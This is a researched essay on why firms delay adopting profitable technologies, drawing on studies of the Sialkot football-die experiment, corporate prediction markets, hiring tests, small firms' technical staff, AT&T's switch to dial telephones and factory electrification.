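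This is good evidence that missing information affects firms' plans, since no price had changed. It is weaker evidence that firms had been unable to tell whether robots would help them, because the figures did not cover what the robots did or earned. Firms may have reasoned that so many competitors were unlikely to be wrong, or they may have feared falling behind. The second motive better fits the finding that firms with large markups were among the most responsive, since these firms face little direct competition and have a comfortable position to lose.

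The difference matters because a firm can learn little about a tool from rivals that copy each other out of fear. In the earlier example, a rival's continued use of a tool was informative only because rivals mostly dropped the tools that didn't work. If rivals instead keep useless tools as often as useful ones, seeing a tool in use leaves its chance of working at the original 5%.

Cullen and colleagues found that the same news had no significant effect on plans for AI, though they could not rule out a modest one. About half of the firms that received no figures already planned to use AI by 2027 (48% for predictive AI and 52% for generative AI), and firms' guesses about AI were closer to the truth, so there was less to correct. The researchers measured only intentions, and UCLA Anderson Review notes that they have not yet checked whether the firms bought any robots.

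Management practices may hardly spread between competitors without a survey to publicise them. When Bloom and colleagues returned to the Indian weaving firms, many of the practices had spread between plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Practices such as keeping a maintenance log or a tidy yarn store are harder for competitors to see than a new factory.

### Why the ignorance might last

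Consultants sell this kind of information, and if it is so valuable, owners should be eager to buy it. The advice given to the Indian plants would have cost each of them perhaps $250,000 at market rates. Bloom and colleagues estimated that it raised annual profits by more than $300,000, enough to recover the cost within a year.

But the owners learned how useful the advice was only by taking it. Owners who think their quality is fine have no reason to call a consultant, and those who do call one can't choose well without some of the knowledge they lack. Even though the researchers offered the advice for free, only 17 of the 66 firms they approached agreed to give the project the management time it required.

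Like the factory owners, the seaweed farmers mistrusted advice. Only about 10% said they would change their methods because a government, a charity or a friend recommended it, while about 40% said they would after seeing results from other plots. Wu and Broughton find that businesses listen more to familiar and trusted sources, but that it is often unclear who those sources are. They also found very few studies of how to prompt firms to adopt a technology, as opposed to simpler things such as answering a survey.

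General information is also much cheaper than information about a particular firm. Anyone can read that efficient motors save electricity, but working out which motors to replace in one factory takes a visit, measurements and an engineer. Each American energy audit cost the government about $7,000. The average plant then spent about $11,300 on the projects it adopted and saved about $11,000 a year. If the plant had also paid for the audit, it would have needed about 1.7 years to recover its spending, longer than the typical plant was willing to wait. The real terms were better, because these figures leave out about a third of the energy projects, but a plant manager could not have known this in advance.

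So firms can go for years without knowing that a tool would help them when the benefit is specific to the firm, hard to see from outside, or in a part of the work that nobody tracks. Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for not adopting a tool that is well known and easy to try on a small scale, as hybrid corn was in Iowa.

Ignorance, like an unmeasured cost, is easy to allege. The cleanest test is to give people only information and see whether they act differently. The table given to the seaweed farmers comes closest to this, and it changed their behavior only a little. The Indian experiment had far larger effects, but it also supplied four months of skilled help.

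It is also hard to say what a firm knows, because a foreman or machine operator may know exactly what a new tool would do and have good reason not to tell the owner.

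## When the people who must use a tool lose by it

Cutters in the football factories of Sialkot, Pakistan, work with metal dies all day, so they know more about them than the owners do. They also had a reason to speak badly of a new die that would have saved the owners money. Atkin and colleagues discovered this largely by accident, after they gave the die away and hardly anyone used it. Their two experiments are the best evidence that misaligned incentives can keep a profitable tool out of use. Some economists suspect that managers block tools for similar reasons, but the evidence is much weaker.

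### A die that saves material

A standard football has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutting them wastes about 8% of a sheet, while cutting pentagons, which leave gaps, wastes 20 to 24%. The usual die in Sialkot cut two pentagons that shared a whole edge. The new die shifted them so they shared half an edge, which packed them more tightly and raised the yield from about 250 pentagons a sheet to at least 272.

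The researchers had first paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, without success. Then one of them noticed the pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. They later learned that mathematicians had published it in 1990 and that Wikipedia's article on pentagons shows it.

For the median firm, the new die lowered the cost of material per pentagon by 6.76%. Pentagons use about a third of the material, and material makes up about 45% of the cost of a ball, so the total cost fell by about 1% (6.76% × 0.33 × 0.45). That is a useful gain in an industry with profit margins of around 8%. The die was slower to use, but this hardly mattered to the firm because cutters' wages were less than half a percent of its costs. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and the firm paid for all the extra time, costs would rise by only 0.15%. A die cost about $100, and the other changes a firm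 might need cost about as much again. The median firm could recover both in 43 days.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die and a 30-minute demonstration to 35 firms, chosen at random. They gave $300 in cash to 18 others, to see whether firms lacked money, and nothing to the remaining 79. They expected the 35 to adopt quickly and planned to study how the die spread from there. After 15 months, only five of the 35 and one of the firms that had received nothing had made more than 1,000 balls with the die.

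The explanations in the previous two sections don't fit this case well. The firms knew about the die, and most had been given one that would pay for itself within weeks. The adopter that had been given nothing was one of the largest firms in the city, and it bought 32 dies in those 15 months, which would make little sense if the dies were unprofitable. Adoption also wasn't clearly related to a firm's size, the quality of its balls or the skill of its staff, although with only six adopters a relationship would be hard to detect.

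### What the cutters stood to lose

More than 90% of the firms paid their cutters by the piece. Cutters paid this way gain nothing when the firm saves material, and they earn less when a new die slows them down.

The loss turned out to be small. In later tests, cutters averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with the new die, compared with the usual 2 minutes 15 seconds. The new die also yielded more pentagons per sheet, so the time per pentagon rose by about 17%. If pentagons take up a third of a cutter's day, hourly earnings would fall by about 5%. But the cutters couldn't know this in advance. If the die had doubled the time they needed for pentagons, they would have lost a quarter of their earnings.

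When the researchers asked 18 firms why they weren't using the die they had received, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. In *We don't hate change, but sometimes change hates us*, one cutter admitted to Marketplace that, because the die meant lower daily wages for cutters, he had told the owner it would not work. At another factory, a cutter privately told the research team that he could get 10 to 12 extra pentagons from a sheet. When the owner walked in and asked, the cutter said 2 to 4. The owner then had him cut a sheet on the spot, which produced 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes, and later adopted the die.

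Two other facts support this explanation. The large firm that bought 32 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus, so they had little to lose by using them. It had introduced salaries years earlier for reasons unrelated to new tools, including a foreign client's wish that all workers earn the legal minimum. In 1994, Sialkot's firms had also replaced a die that cut one pentagon at a time with one that cut two. That die saved no material but let cutters work faster and so earn more. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

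### Why owners listen to biased advice

An owner should realise that cutters dislike slower tools, so it seems odd to take their word for it. Atkin and colleagues explain this with a model of an informed worker, an uninformed owner and a piece rate fixed in advance. A new die can be one of three types, and only the cutter knows which:

| The new die | Does the owner want it? | Does the cutter want it? |
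|---|---|---|
| Slower, saves nothing | No | No |
| Slower, saves material | Yes | No |
| Faster, saves nothing | Yes | Yes |

The owner and the cutter disagree only about a slower die that saves material. The cutter's advice is therefore usually useful, and an owner who ignored it would miss out on faster dies. But the cutter will speak against any slower die, whether or not it saves material, so the owner can't tell from a bad report which kind it is.

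Suppose the owner first gives a new die a 70% chance of being slower and useless, a 10% chance of being slower but saving material, and a 20% chance of being faster. A bad report from the cutter rules out the faster die, which leaves a 10 in 80 chance, or 12.5%, that the die saves material. If a useless die would cost the owner $100 and a material-saving one would bring in $400, adopting after a bad report loses $37.50 on average. The owner therefore turns the die down, even knowing that the cutter may be hiding the fact that it saves material.

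The model's weakness is its assumption that the owner can't check the cutters' advice. Real owners could count pentagons, and the researchers had shown each of them the die at work. Atkin and colleagues think the owners attributed the researchers' confidence to inexperience in the industry. That is plausible, but it means the cutters' advice mattered partly because the owners trusted outsiders so little.

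### Paying the cutters to show what the die could do

If the cutters were holding back adoption, paying them should lead more firms to adopt the die. In September 2013 the researchers went back to the 31 firms that had received the die and were still making footballs, reminded each firm about it and offered another demonstration. At 15 of the firms, chosen at random, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, about a month's earnings each. Printers put the logos on the panels, and some feared that the new layout would slow them down too. To earn the full bonus, the cutter had to cut 272 pentagons from a sheet within three minutes, in front of the owner.

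Five of the 13 firms in the bonus group that had not yet adopted the die did so within six months. None of the 13 non-adopters in the comparison group adopted it in that time, though one did in the following six months.

The two bonuses together came to $270, and the die would save the median firm about $413 a month, so a firm that paid the bonuses itself would have recovered the money in about 20 days. A firm with several cutters might have to pay each of them, but the median saving per cutter was still about $149 a month, enough to recover $270 per cutter within two months.

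The money could have worked by covering a switching cost that the researchers had failed to measure, such as the owner's time, but only if that cost fell within a narrow range. Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation against the firms' behaviour. At 25% a year, the highest interest rate any firm reported, an indefinite saving of $149 a month is worth about $8,000 today. If the owner thinks the die has an even chance of working as promised, that falls to $4,000. An owner who turns it down must then expect hidden costs of more than $4,000. The researchers' whole offer, including $50 for the owner's expenses, was worth $320, so it could have changed the decision only of an owner who expected hidden costs of between $4,000 and $4,320.

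The figures differ between firms, but five of 13 are unlikely to have had costs so close to their own break-even points. In simulations, a $320 subsidy alone raised adoption by 1 to 10 percentage points under most assumptions about owners' beliefs, whereas the real offer raised it by 32 points. The simulated effect came close to 32 points only when owners were assumed to think the die had a 1% chance of working.

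A reminder alone doesn't explain the result, because the comparison firms got the same reminder and did nothing for six months. The bonus may have convinced owners that the researchers believed in the die, which is harder to rule out. Atkin and colleagues doubt it, because they had already spent far more than $320 per firm on surveys. Owners offered the bonus also heard an explanation of the conflict of interest and could watch their own cutter succeed, so the effect of the payment alone is unknown.

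With only 31 firms, the result could also be due to luck. The researchers therefore calculated the effect they would have found under each of the 25.9 million ways they could have divided the firms, keeping every firm's behaviour the same. None gave a larger six-month effect than the real division. The one-year result is weaker, since about 6% of the divisions gave a larger effect, or 12% with a stricter definition of adoption. The experiment is good evidence that cutters were holding back adoption of the die in Sialkot, but a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere.

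### Why owners did not change the pay themselves

The obvious solution was to pay cutters more for using the die, and one owner said he paid them an extra 100 rupees (about $1) a day to do so. Atkin and colleagues offer two possible reasons why so few others did this. The owners may not have thought of it, just as they had not thought of the die, or they may have considered it and decided that changing the pay would cause more trouble than it was worth.

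Of the 18 owners who responded, six said that workers would come to expect more such payments. The next most common answers were that workers would think it unfair and that the owners had not thought of the idea. Pay in Sialkot also changes slowly. Ten of 24 firms kept their head cutter's wage the same for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4%. Cutters overwhelmingly said it was not their place to suggest a different way of paying them.

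The researchers prefer the explanation that changing the pay was too much trouble because useful new tools are so rare in this trade, though they can't distinguish it from the other explanation with their data. If they are right, an industry that has gone decades without much new technology will be especially slow to adopt a good tool, because it has had no reason to set up pay that rewards workers for helping.

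The bonus also worked partly because anyone could check the technology's benefit by counting the pentagons. Robert Gibbons, an economist at MIT, told Marketplace that the benefits of a new technology are usually harder to demonstrate, and that workers may wonder whether their boss is misleading them. One Sialkot cutter turned down the $150 because he expected the owner to keep the savings, and said the money was not worth the "tensions in future".

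### Forecasts that managers do not want

Managers have more power than cutters to keep a tool out. The best-documented tool that some economists accuse them of blocking is the corporate prediction market, where employees bet, usually with play money, on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. Supporters hope that employees will reveal in their bets what they would not tell their boss. A contract might pay 1 if the project finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 0.30, the bettors collectively put the chance of finishing on time at about 30%.

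These markets forecast fairly well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied those at Google, Ford and a company that makes basic materials. When forecasting Ford's weekly car sales, the market had an average squared error 25% lower than that of the company's expert forecasters, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The markets at the other two companies also beat in-house experts' forecasts, but those were rough estimates made to set up the bets. Google's bettors were too optimistic about the company at first, though this faded. Cowgill had helped to start Google's market, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

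Google's prediction market sometimes changed what managers did. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and bettors gave it poor odds. At a company meeting, another executive joked about being shocked at "the lack of brown-nosing", then described how the company had changed its plans in response to the odds. Google filled the post that quarter.

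Few companies have kept such markets going, however. Robin Hanson, an economist who pioneered these markets and has tried to sell them to firms, responded to praise for the study by pointing out that the companies in it had discontinued their markets, according to the personal blog Information Transfer Economics (2015). In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he wrote that firms usually accept that the forecasts are cheap and more accurate, but still aren't interested.

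Robin Hanson argues that accurate forecasts are good for the firm but inconvenient for its managers. Leaders attract support by seeming impressive, which is harder when everyone can look up how their predictions turned out. After a project fails, a public record that colleagues had doubted it from the start makes its manager easy to blame. Forecasts can also interfere with motivation, because a team tends to work hardest when it thinks it might just make a deadline. A manager may therefore not want the team to learn that its chance is 5%, or 95%. He gave a similar answer in the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* (2026), saying that new ways of making decisions are hard to introduce because people in charge have to put their own positions at risk.

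The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. *Prediction Market Quotes*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, relays remarks that an unnamed promoter of prediction markets reported hearing. In one, the head of a bank praises a system for spotting risks but refuses to use it, because only the chief executive and those who report to him should tell the board about hidden dangers. The remark fits the theory closely, but it is second-hand, anonymous and chosen by someone who already believed the theory.

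The history of Google's markets is better documented and supports Hanson only in part. Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) says little about threatened managers. It reports that about a fifth of the company's employees placed bets in the first market's early years. The market's creators had mainly wanted to turn it into a public product, but American gambling law prevented this, and lobbying to change the law failed after the financial crisis. The market closed in 2011, after most of the team had moved on.

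They mattered more in the case of Google's second prediction market, which Schwarz himself launched in 2020. He offered it to the managers who forecast how much computing equipment and power the company's data centres would need, where a mistake could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most agreed that it would make the forecasts more accurate. But the company judged them on other things, such as how transparent and easy to adjust the forecasts were, so they stood to gain little from greater accuracy. The market might also have disrupted the forecasting process, which helped settle which parts of the business got scarce resources.

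Like the cutters, they would have had most of the trouble while the firm received most of the benefit. That was reason enough to resist, even for people who were neither vain nor afraid of blame. Earlier, a vice-president at the self-driving car company Waymo had told Schwarz that Schwarz's forecasts would help divisions share safety data, which was a problem because the vice-president's own division wanted to restrict it. The restriction may have been sensible, since Waymo had recently been through a lawsuit over stolen trade secrets.

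Schwarz mostly blames himself for not finding out what managers needed. Before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, his market took forecasts on when Google would add language models to its own products, but executives would have had more use for forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI. He also cites *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) for the point that such a market has to cost less than its information is worth. Econlib (2011) objected to Hanson that competition should drive out firms that forecast badly. One reader replied that he had dropped betting markets at his own company because they took up more management time than they were worth.

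A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested letting only the chief executive see a prediction market's prices and decide what to do with them. Trying this would help show why managers reject such markets. If they mainly fear exposure, they should be much keener on a private market than on a public one. If the forecasts aren't worth the trouble, they should turn down both. The questions asked also matter, because a forecast about a competitor embarrasses nobody inside the firm.

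### Managers who overrule hiring tests

*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, measures more directly what happens when managers set a tool aside. It covers 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

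Some managers often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, the more often a manager overruled the test, the sooner their recruits tended to leave. Where the researchers could also measure output per hour, they found no sign that these recruits were more productive. If the managers had noticed something that the test missed, their recruits should have done at least as well as those of managers who followed it.

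So the managers were using a good tool badly, but the study does not show that they had anything to lose by using it well. They may have enjoyed choosing people they liked, which would be a conflict of interest with the firm. They may equally have trusted their own judgement too much, which would be closer to the ignorance of the seaweed farmers, who never noticed which pod size did best. Showing managers how long the people they chose had stayed would help distinguish these explanations, because a manager who was merely mistaken should start to follow the test.

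### Rank, pay and headcount

People often say that managers resist labour-saving tools because their rank and pay depend on how many people they manage. For example, a tool might let a manager's department do the same work with 25 staff instead of 40, saving the firm $750,000 a year. If the smaller department puts the manager in a grade that pays $15,000 a year less, the manager has a good reason to find fault with the tool. Senior executives may never hear about the tool, or may hear only that it doesn't suit the department.

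But the firm could offer this manager a $30,000 raise for adopting the tool, and both would come out well ahead. So the claim holds only if something else stops firms from making such offers. The explanations from Sialkot could apply here too. Senior executives may not realise there is a conflict, or may worry that every other manager will ask for the same deal. Managers may also doubt that the firm would keep its promise once the staff had gone.

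The Sialkot case provides no direct evidence for the headcount motive, because the owners made the decision themselves and the new die needed slightly more labour. Atkin and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by James Dow and Enrico Perotti in which people inside a firm block a technology that would reduce their share of its gains. That paper shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. The well-known historical cases of resistance to labour-saving machines mostly involve skilled craftsmen who feared for their livelihoods because their skills were about to lose their value, which is a different motive from protecting the size of a department.

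A large staff is not good evidence of the motive either. A manager may keep people on because dismissing them is expensive, because the tool handles only the easy cases, or because other departments rely on their work, the way much of AT&T relied on its telephone operators. Any of these reasons would also lead the manager to refuse the tool, and the manager might be right.

However, if managers resist tools to protect their headcount, they should welcome a tool that lets the same staff do more and resist an equally profitable one that does the same work with fewer people. The other reasons don't predict this difference. Managers' resistance should weaken if the firm stops tying their pay grades to department size. It should also be weaker in departments that are growing or have posts they can't fill, because a tool can do work there that would otherwise require new hires, without reducing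 the current staff.

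## How a firm's staffing decides what it can use

A firm can be unable to use a good tool even when it knows about the tool, wants it and has nobody inside who would lose by it. It may have no one who can choose the right model, install it and keep it running. Many small American machine shops seem to have had this problem in the 1980s. Or it may have plenty of engineers but be so organized around certain workers that a machine can't simply replace them. AT&T, the American telephone company, was in this position and took most of a century to replace its operators.

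### Knowing enough to learn more

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. The paper argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm's staff already know about related subjects. To show that related knowledge also helps individuals learn, it cites an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal.

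One engineer who follows new developments may not be enough for a firm to use them, because colleagues need some background of their own to make use of what the engineer explains. Firms acquire much of this background as a by-product of doing research or running production, so a firm that has never worked in a field will find it hard to judge what is new in it.

Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case lockout. A firm that stops learning about a fast-moving field no longer recognises the signs that it should reconsider, and it has more to catch up on every year. Staying out can then be sensible even after the firm finds out what it is missing. The theory is plausible, but Cohen and Levinthal tested it on firms' research spending, which is weak evidence of how often lockout keeps firms from adopting tools.

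*Techies and Firm Level Productivity* (Harrigan, Reshef and Toubal, 2023) uses data on French firms from 2011 to 2019 that sort employees into almost 500 occupations. It classes 58 of these as technical, including engineers, technicians and computer specialists. In an average year, 71.8% of manufacturers in the sample employed technical staff, compared with 19.9% of other firms.

Among manufacturers that started out equally productive, those with technical staff were about 4% more productive a year later than those without. Outside manufacturing, the difference was about 6%. Since roughly nine-tenths of a productivity lead carries over from one year to the next, the yearly gains accumulate, and Harrigan and colleagues estimate that the long-run difference is over 45%. Outside manufacturing, the gain came from staff who look after computers, equipment and production methods, and research staff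 made no significant contribution. This suggests that the gain there comes more from using other people's inventions than from making new ones.

### Why small firms go without engineers

If technical staff are so useful, it is odd that four in five French firms outside manufacturing have none. Harrigan and colleagues explain this with a small model, in which technical workers raise the logarithm of a firm's productivity by

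β ln(T/τ)

where T is the number of technical workers, τ is the number a firm needs before they make any difference, and β measures how much they help beyond that point. If T is below τ, the gain is zero. Each worker costs a wage, and employing any at all may bring a further fixed cost.

Suppose β is 0.05, τ is one worker, a technician costs $80,000 a year and there is no further fixed cost. Two technicians then raise productivity by 0.05 × ln 2, or about 3.5%. If a firm keeps the whole gain as profit, the gain before paying the technicians is worth about $555,000 a year to a firm with sales of $16 million, but only $111,000 to one with sales of $3.2 million. The two technicians cost $160,000 a year at either firm. The larger firm should hire ten technicians in all. The smaller firm should hire none, because it would lose money on any number of them, even if its owner knew exactly what they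 could do.

Small firms find it harder to afford an engineer because the salary does not shrink with the firm's output, though a start-up made up mostly of engineers avoids this problem. A small firm that already has one engineer may have little of that engineer's time to spare. Kelley and Brooks point out in *External Learning Opportunities and the Diffusion of Process Innovations to Small Firms* that getting a new machine to work takes time away from other design and production problems, and the firm may deliver late and lose orders.

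Kelley and Brooks studied programmable machine tools, which are software-controlled machines that cut and shape metal. They surveyed American plants in 21 industries in the winter of 1986–87 and received answers from 1,015 production managers. Every plant used machine tools of some kind. A firm could add programmable ones one at a time, alongside its old machines, and they had become cheaper and easier to use. Yet 57% of plants had none. Of the firms that had not bought any in the previous five years, fewer than a third had ever considered buying one.

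Company size made a large difference. An otherwise average plant had about a 40% chance of having at least one programmable machine if its company had fewer than 20 employees, 83% if it had about 500, and 96% if it had more than 10,000. Large companies also tend to have larger workshops, which have more use for such machines, but Kelley and Brooks were able to estimate the two effects separately. They estimated that a fivefold increase in company size multiplies the odds of adoption by about 2.5, while a fivefold increase in the plant's number of machine tools multiplies them by only about 1.5.

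This fits the idea that a small plant can borrow engineers from a large parent. Jibril and Roper report a similar pattern across advanced technologies. Firms that belong to a group adopt more of them, possibly because they can draw on the parent's knowledge. But a large parent also has more money. The plants without programmable machines had invested less than a third as much per employee in new equipment of any kind, so some may have lacked cash as well as engineers.

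Many non-adopters may also have been right not to buy programmable machines. Plants that paid machinists about $20 an hour were more than twice as likely to have one as those that paid about $5, as one would expect, since saving labour is worth more where wages are higher. Two-thirds of the non-adopters thought the machines would take too long to pay for themselves. A firm with no engineer can't easily check that estimate, but if it had to hire one to use the machine, the added salary cost could make the estimate correct.

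### Whether the engineer or the plan comes first

A firm that has decided to buy new machines may hire an engineer to install them. The French data would then show the hire first and the rise in productivity a year later, the same pattern as if the engineer had caused the rise. Harrigan and colleagues compare firms that were equally productive the year before, which helps rule out that better firms simply employ more technicians, but the firms may still have had different plans. They called their estimate a causal effect in the working paper, but only an effect in the abstract of the journal version.

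The size of the long-run estimate is another reason for caution. If technical staff really made a manufacturer 45% more productive, it would be surprising for more than a quarter of manufacturers to employ none, even allowing for the cost to small firms.

A firm that plans to adopt a tool before it hires an engineer may be unable to carry out the plan without one. Whether the plan comes before the hire still matters for speeding up adoption, because lending engineers could help a good deal at firms that have plans but no staff, but might help very little at firms with no plans.

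The same problem affects Kelley and Brooks's most striking result, which concerns outside help. Among companies with fewer than 20 employees, a plant had an 18% chance of having a programmable machine if its manager learned about new technology only from brochures and newsletters. The chance was 65% if the manager also dealt with equipment salespeople, swapped advice with other firms, went to trade meetings and got technical help from customers. In companies with 500 or more employees, the chance was already 94% without such contacts and 99% with them.

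This is consistent with outsiders standing in for missing engineers, but managers may have got to know the salespeople by buying machines from them. Of the plants with programmable machines, 71% had installed some more than five years earlier, and Kelley and Brooks acknowledge they can't tell what had changed since. The jump from 18% to 65% is therefore probably larger than the effect of contacts alone.

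### Why firms do not simply buy the skill

A firm that needs an engineer for only one day a week could share one with four others through a consultancy. French firms seem to do this rarely. Harrigan and colleagues found that computing and research consultancies supplied less than 3% of the hours technical staff worked in 2019. The true share of outside help is higher, because technicians whom machine makers send to their customers count as the machine makers' own employees.

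Cohen and Levinthal argue that hiring staff or consultants has limits because much of the knowledge a firm needs is specific to that firm. An engineer needs to understand the firm's routines, unusual requirements and other equipment, and can learn much of this only by working there. They cite evidence that even new permanent technical staff take considerable time to fit in.

For some tasks, however, paying for specialist skills works well. Anderson and McKenzie (2020), in *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, compared four kinds of help in a randomised experiment in Nigeria: training the owner, sending in a consultant, bringing a specialist onto the staff, and contracting work out to specialists. The World Bank describes the sample as 753 firms with 2 to 15 workers in Lagos and Abuja. Both uses of specialists improved business practices more than training did,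 and at least as much as consulting did, at half the cost. They also led to faster growth in sales and profits over two years.

Firms were chosen at random to get a specialist, so their own plans cannot explain the result. It is the best evidence here that adding a skilled person changes what a small firm does. According to VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success*, a summary of the research, firms kept at least a third of the specialists after the subsidy ended. Those firms had gone without a specialist they were willing to pay for. One reason was that they lacked information about the market for such services, whereas the project had checked the providers' quality and given firms a list to choose from. The other firms may have found that a specialist was not worth the full price to such a small business.

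The Nigerian firms also bought help with tasks such as digital marketing, which an outsider can do without changing much else in the firm. Outside help is harder to use for a machine at the centre of production, because many other people's work depends on it.

### Ninety years to replace the operators

AT&T should have found automation easy. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that it had capital, sophisticated managers and a subsidiary that made its equipment. It also had a strong reason to automate, because by the 1920s over half of its workforce were telephone operators, who connected calls by hand at a switchboard.

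Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. He offered it to the Bell System (AT&T and its regional companies), but Bell did not reply, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service had reached 32% of the system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange switched to dial in 1978.

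AT&T at first had good reason not to adopt automatic switching. In its trials in the early 1900s, the equipment saved little money and did not improve service, and the machines took another decade to match the operators' speed and accuracy. In 1917 the company began recommending them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

But besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers, and helped callers who had trouble getting through. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and numbers on the assumption that a person would answer. In a large city, for example, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. Printing letters beside the numbers solved this by letting callers dial the first three letters of the exchange's name.

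Each changeover also required new handsets and directories, and sometimes a new building. The company had to teach the public to dial, find temporary operators for jobs that were about to disappear, and get regulators to approve any new prices. The permanent staff changed too. Using census records for cities of up to 100,000 people, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that a changeover cut the number of operators by nearly half, while the telephone companies took on more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

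Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how one task can delay mechanising all the others. Suppose a company has eight departments, each of which does its own task and relies on call switching. For each department, mechanising the switching saves $10,000 and mechanising the department's own task saves another $10,000, but a mismatch between the two costs $15,000. If the company mechanises only the switching, it loses $5,000 per department, or $40,000, before paying for the machine. If it mechanises everything, it saves $160,000 before paying for the nine conversions, so it should keep its operators until those conversions cost less than that. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that AI has spread faster in fraud detection than in drug discovery for a similar reason, because fraud detection fits more easily into existing work.

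Telephone operators had far more to lose from new technology than the cutters in Sialkot did. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* uses census records to show that operators whose exchanges converted to dial were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later. But AT&T did not have to rely on operators to learn how well the switches worked, because its engineers had been testing them almost continuously since 1907.

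Regulation is another possible cause of the delay. Regulators limited AT&T's return on capital, which could have weakened its incentive to cut costs. But the company could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices, so the rules may have encouraged mechanisation. Feigenbaum and Gross add that automating telephone exchanges also took decades under different rules, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. The comparison is less useful for judging the effect of monopoly, because state postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

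The operators' many duties best explain why AT&T took thirty years to start converting its exchanges, though the poor quality of early switches was also part of the reason. Those duties explain less of the next sixty years, when the company knew how to convert an exchange and was working its way from large cities to small towns.

Dial service came first to large cities because operators became less efficient as an exchange grew. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. Costs need not have risen a hundredfold, since most pairs of subscribers never called each other, but operators in a big city had more exchange names to learn and more switchboard positions to reach, and often had to pass a call through a colleague. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service,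 compared with 7% of places outside the top 500.

The very smallest exchanges could be an exception, because an operator on duty all night costs the same however few people call. Independent companies used Strowger's switches in rural areas for this reason, and Bell used automatic switches as a stopgap in small markets until those markets had enough business to justify an operator. But where Bell already had operators in a small town, replacing them saved little. The last exchange to change over, on California's Santa Catalina Island, served a population of about 2,000.

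## When the gains wait for the organisation to be rebuilt

AT&T had to redesign much of its system before machines could replace its operators. A factory owner who bought an electric motor in 1890 could avoid such a redesign by using the motor to turn whatever the steam engine had turned. Many early buyers did this and gained little. The large gains came later, in factories whose owners had planned the building and the work around electricity.

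If this pattern is general, a general-purpose technology brings most of its gains after firms make complementary investments. Early adopters will often gain little, and firms that hold back may be right to do so. Stanford economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). According to the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he was trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

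### One engine for the whole factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories drove their machines before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

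Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Factories were built several floors high around the engine, as History News Network recounts in a popular version of David's argument, and belts passed between floors through holes that helped fires spread.

American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Two years later Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower. In 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power. Factories that switched to electricity at first mostly put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms in a Connecticut textile mill. This arrangement let a mill draw power from a river some distance away, but the work inside went on much as before.

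The next step was group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady was probably the first large example, with 43 motors. A factory could now stop one department without stopping the others, and put departments in places that shafts from a central engine could not easily reach. The Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory in 1897 with workshops in six separate wings.

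Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was 0.75% of costs (25% of 3%). The fuel saving alone gave an owner with a working steam engine little reason to replace it.

### A motor on every machine

The last step was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's maximum load, so together the motors needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. The shared motor needed only enough power for the group's average load, because the machines rarely all worked hard at once.

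But a factory without shafts could arrange its machines in the order the work was done, so that materials travelled less. It could move one machine without disturbing the others, and overhead cranes could run where the shafts had been. The Government Printing Office added 40 presses without enlarging its building. The roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter. Buteau, in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, a blog summary of David's paper, adds that the buildings could also be single-storey.

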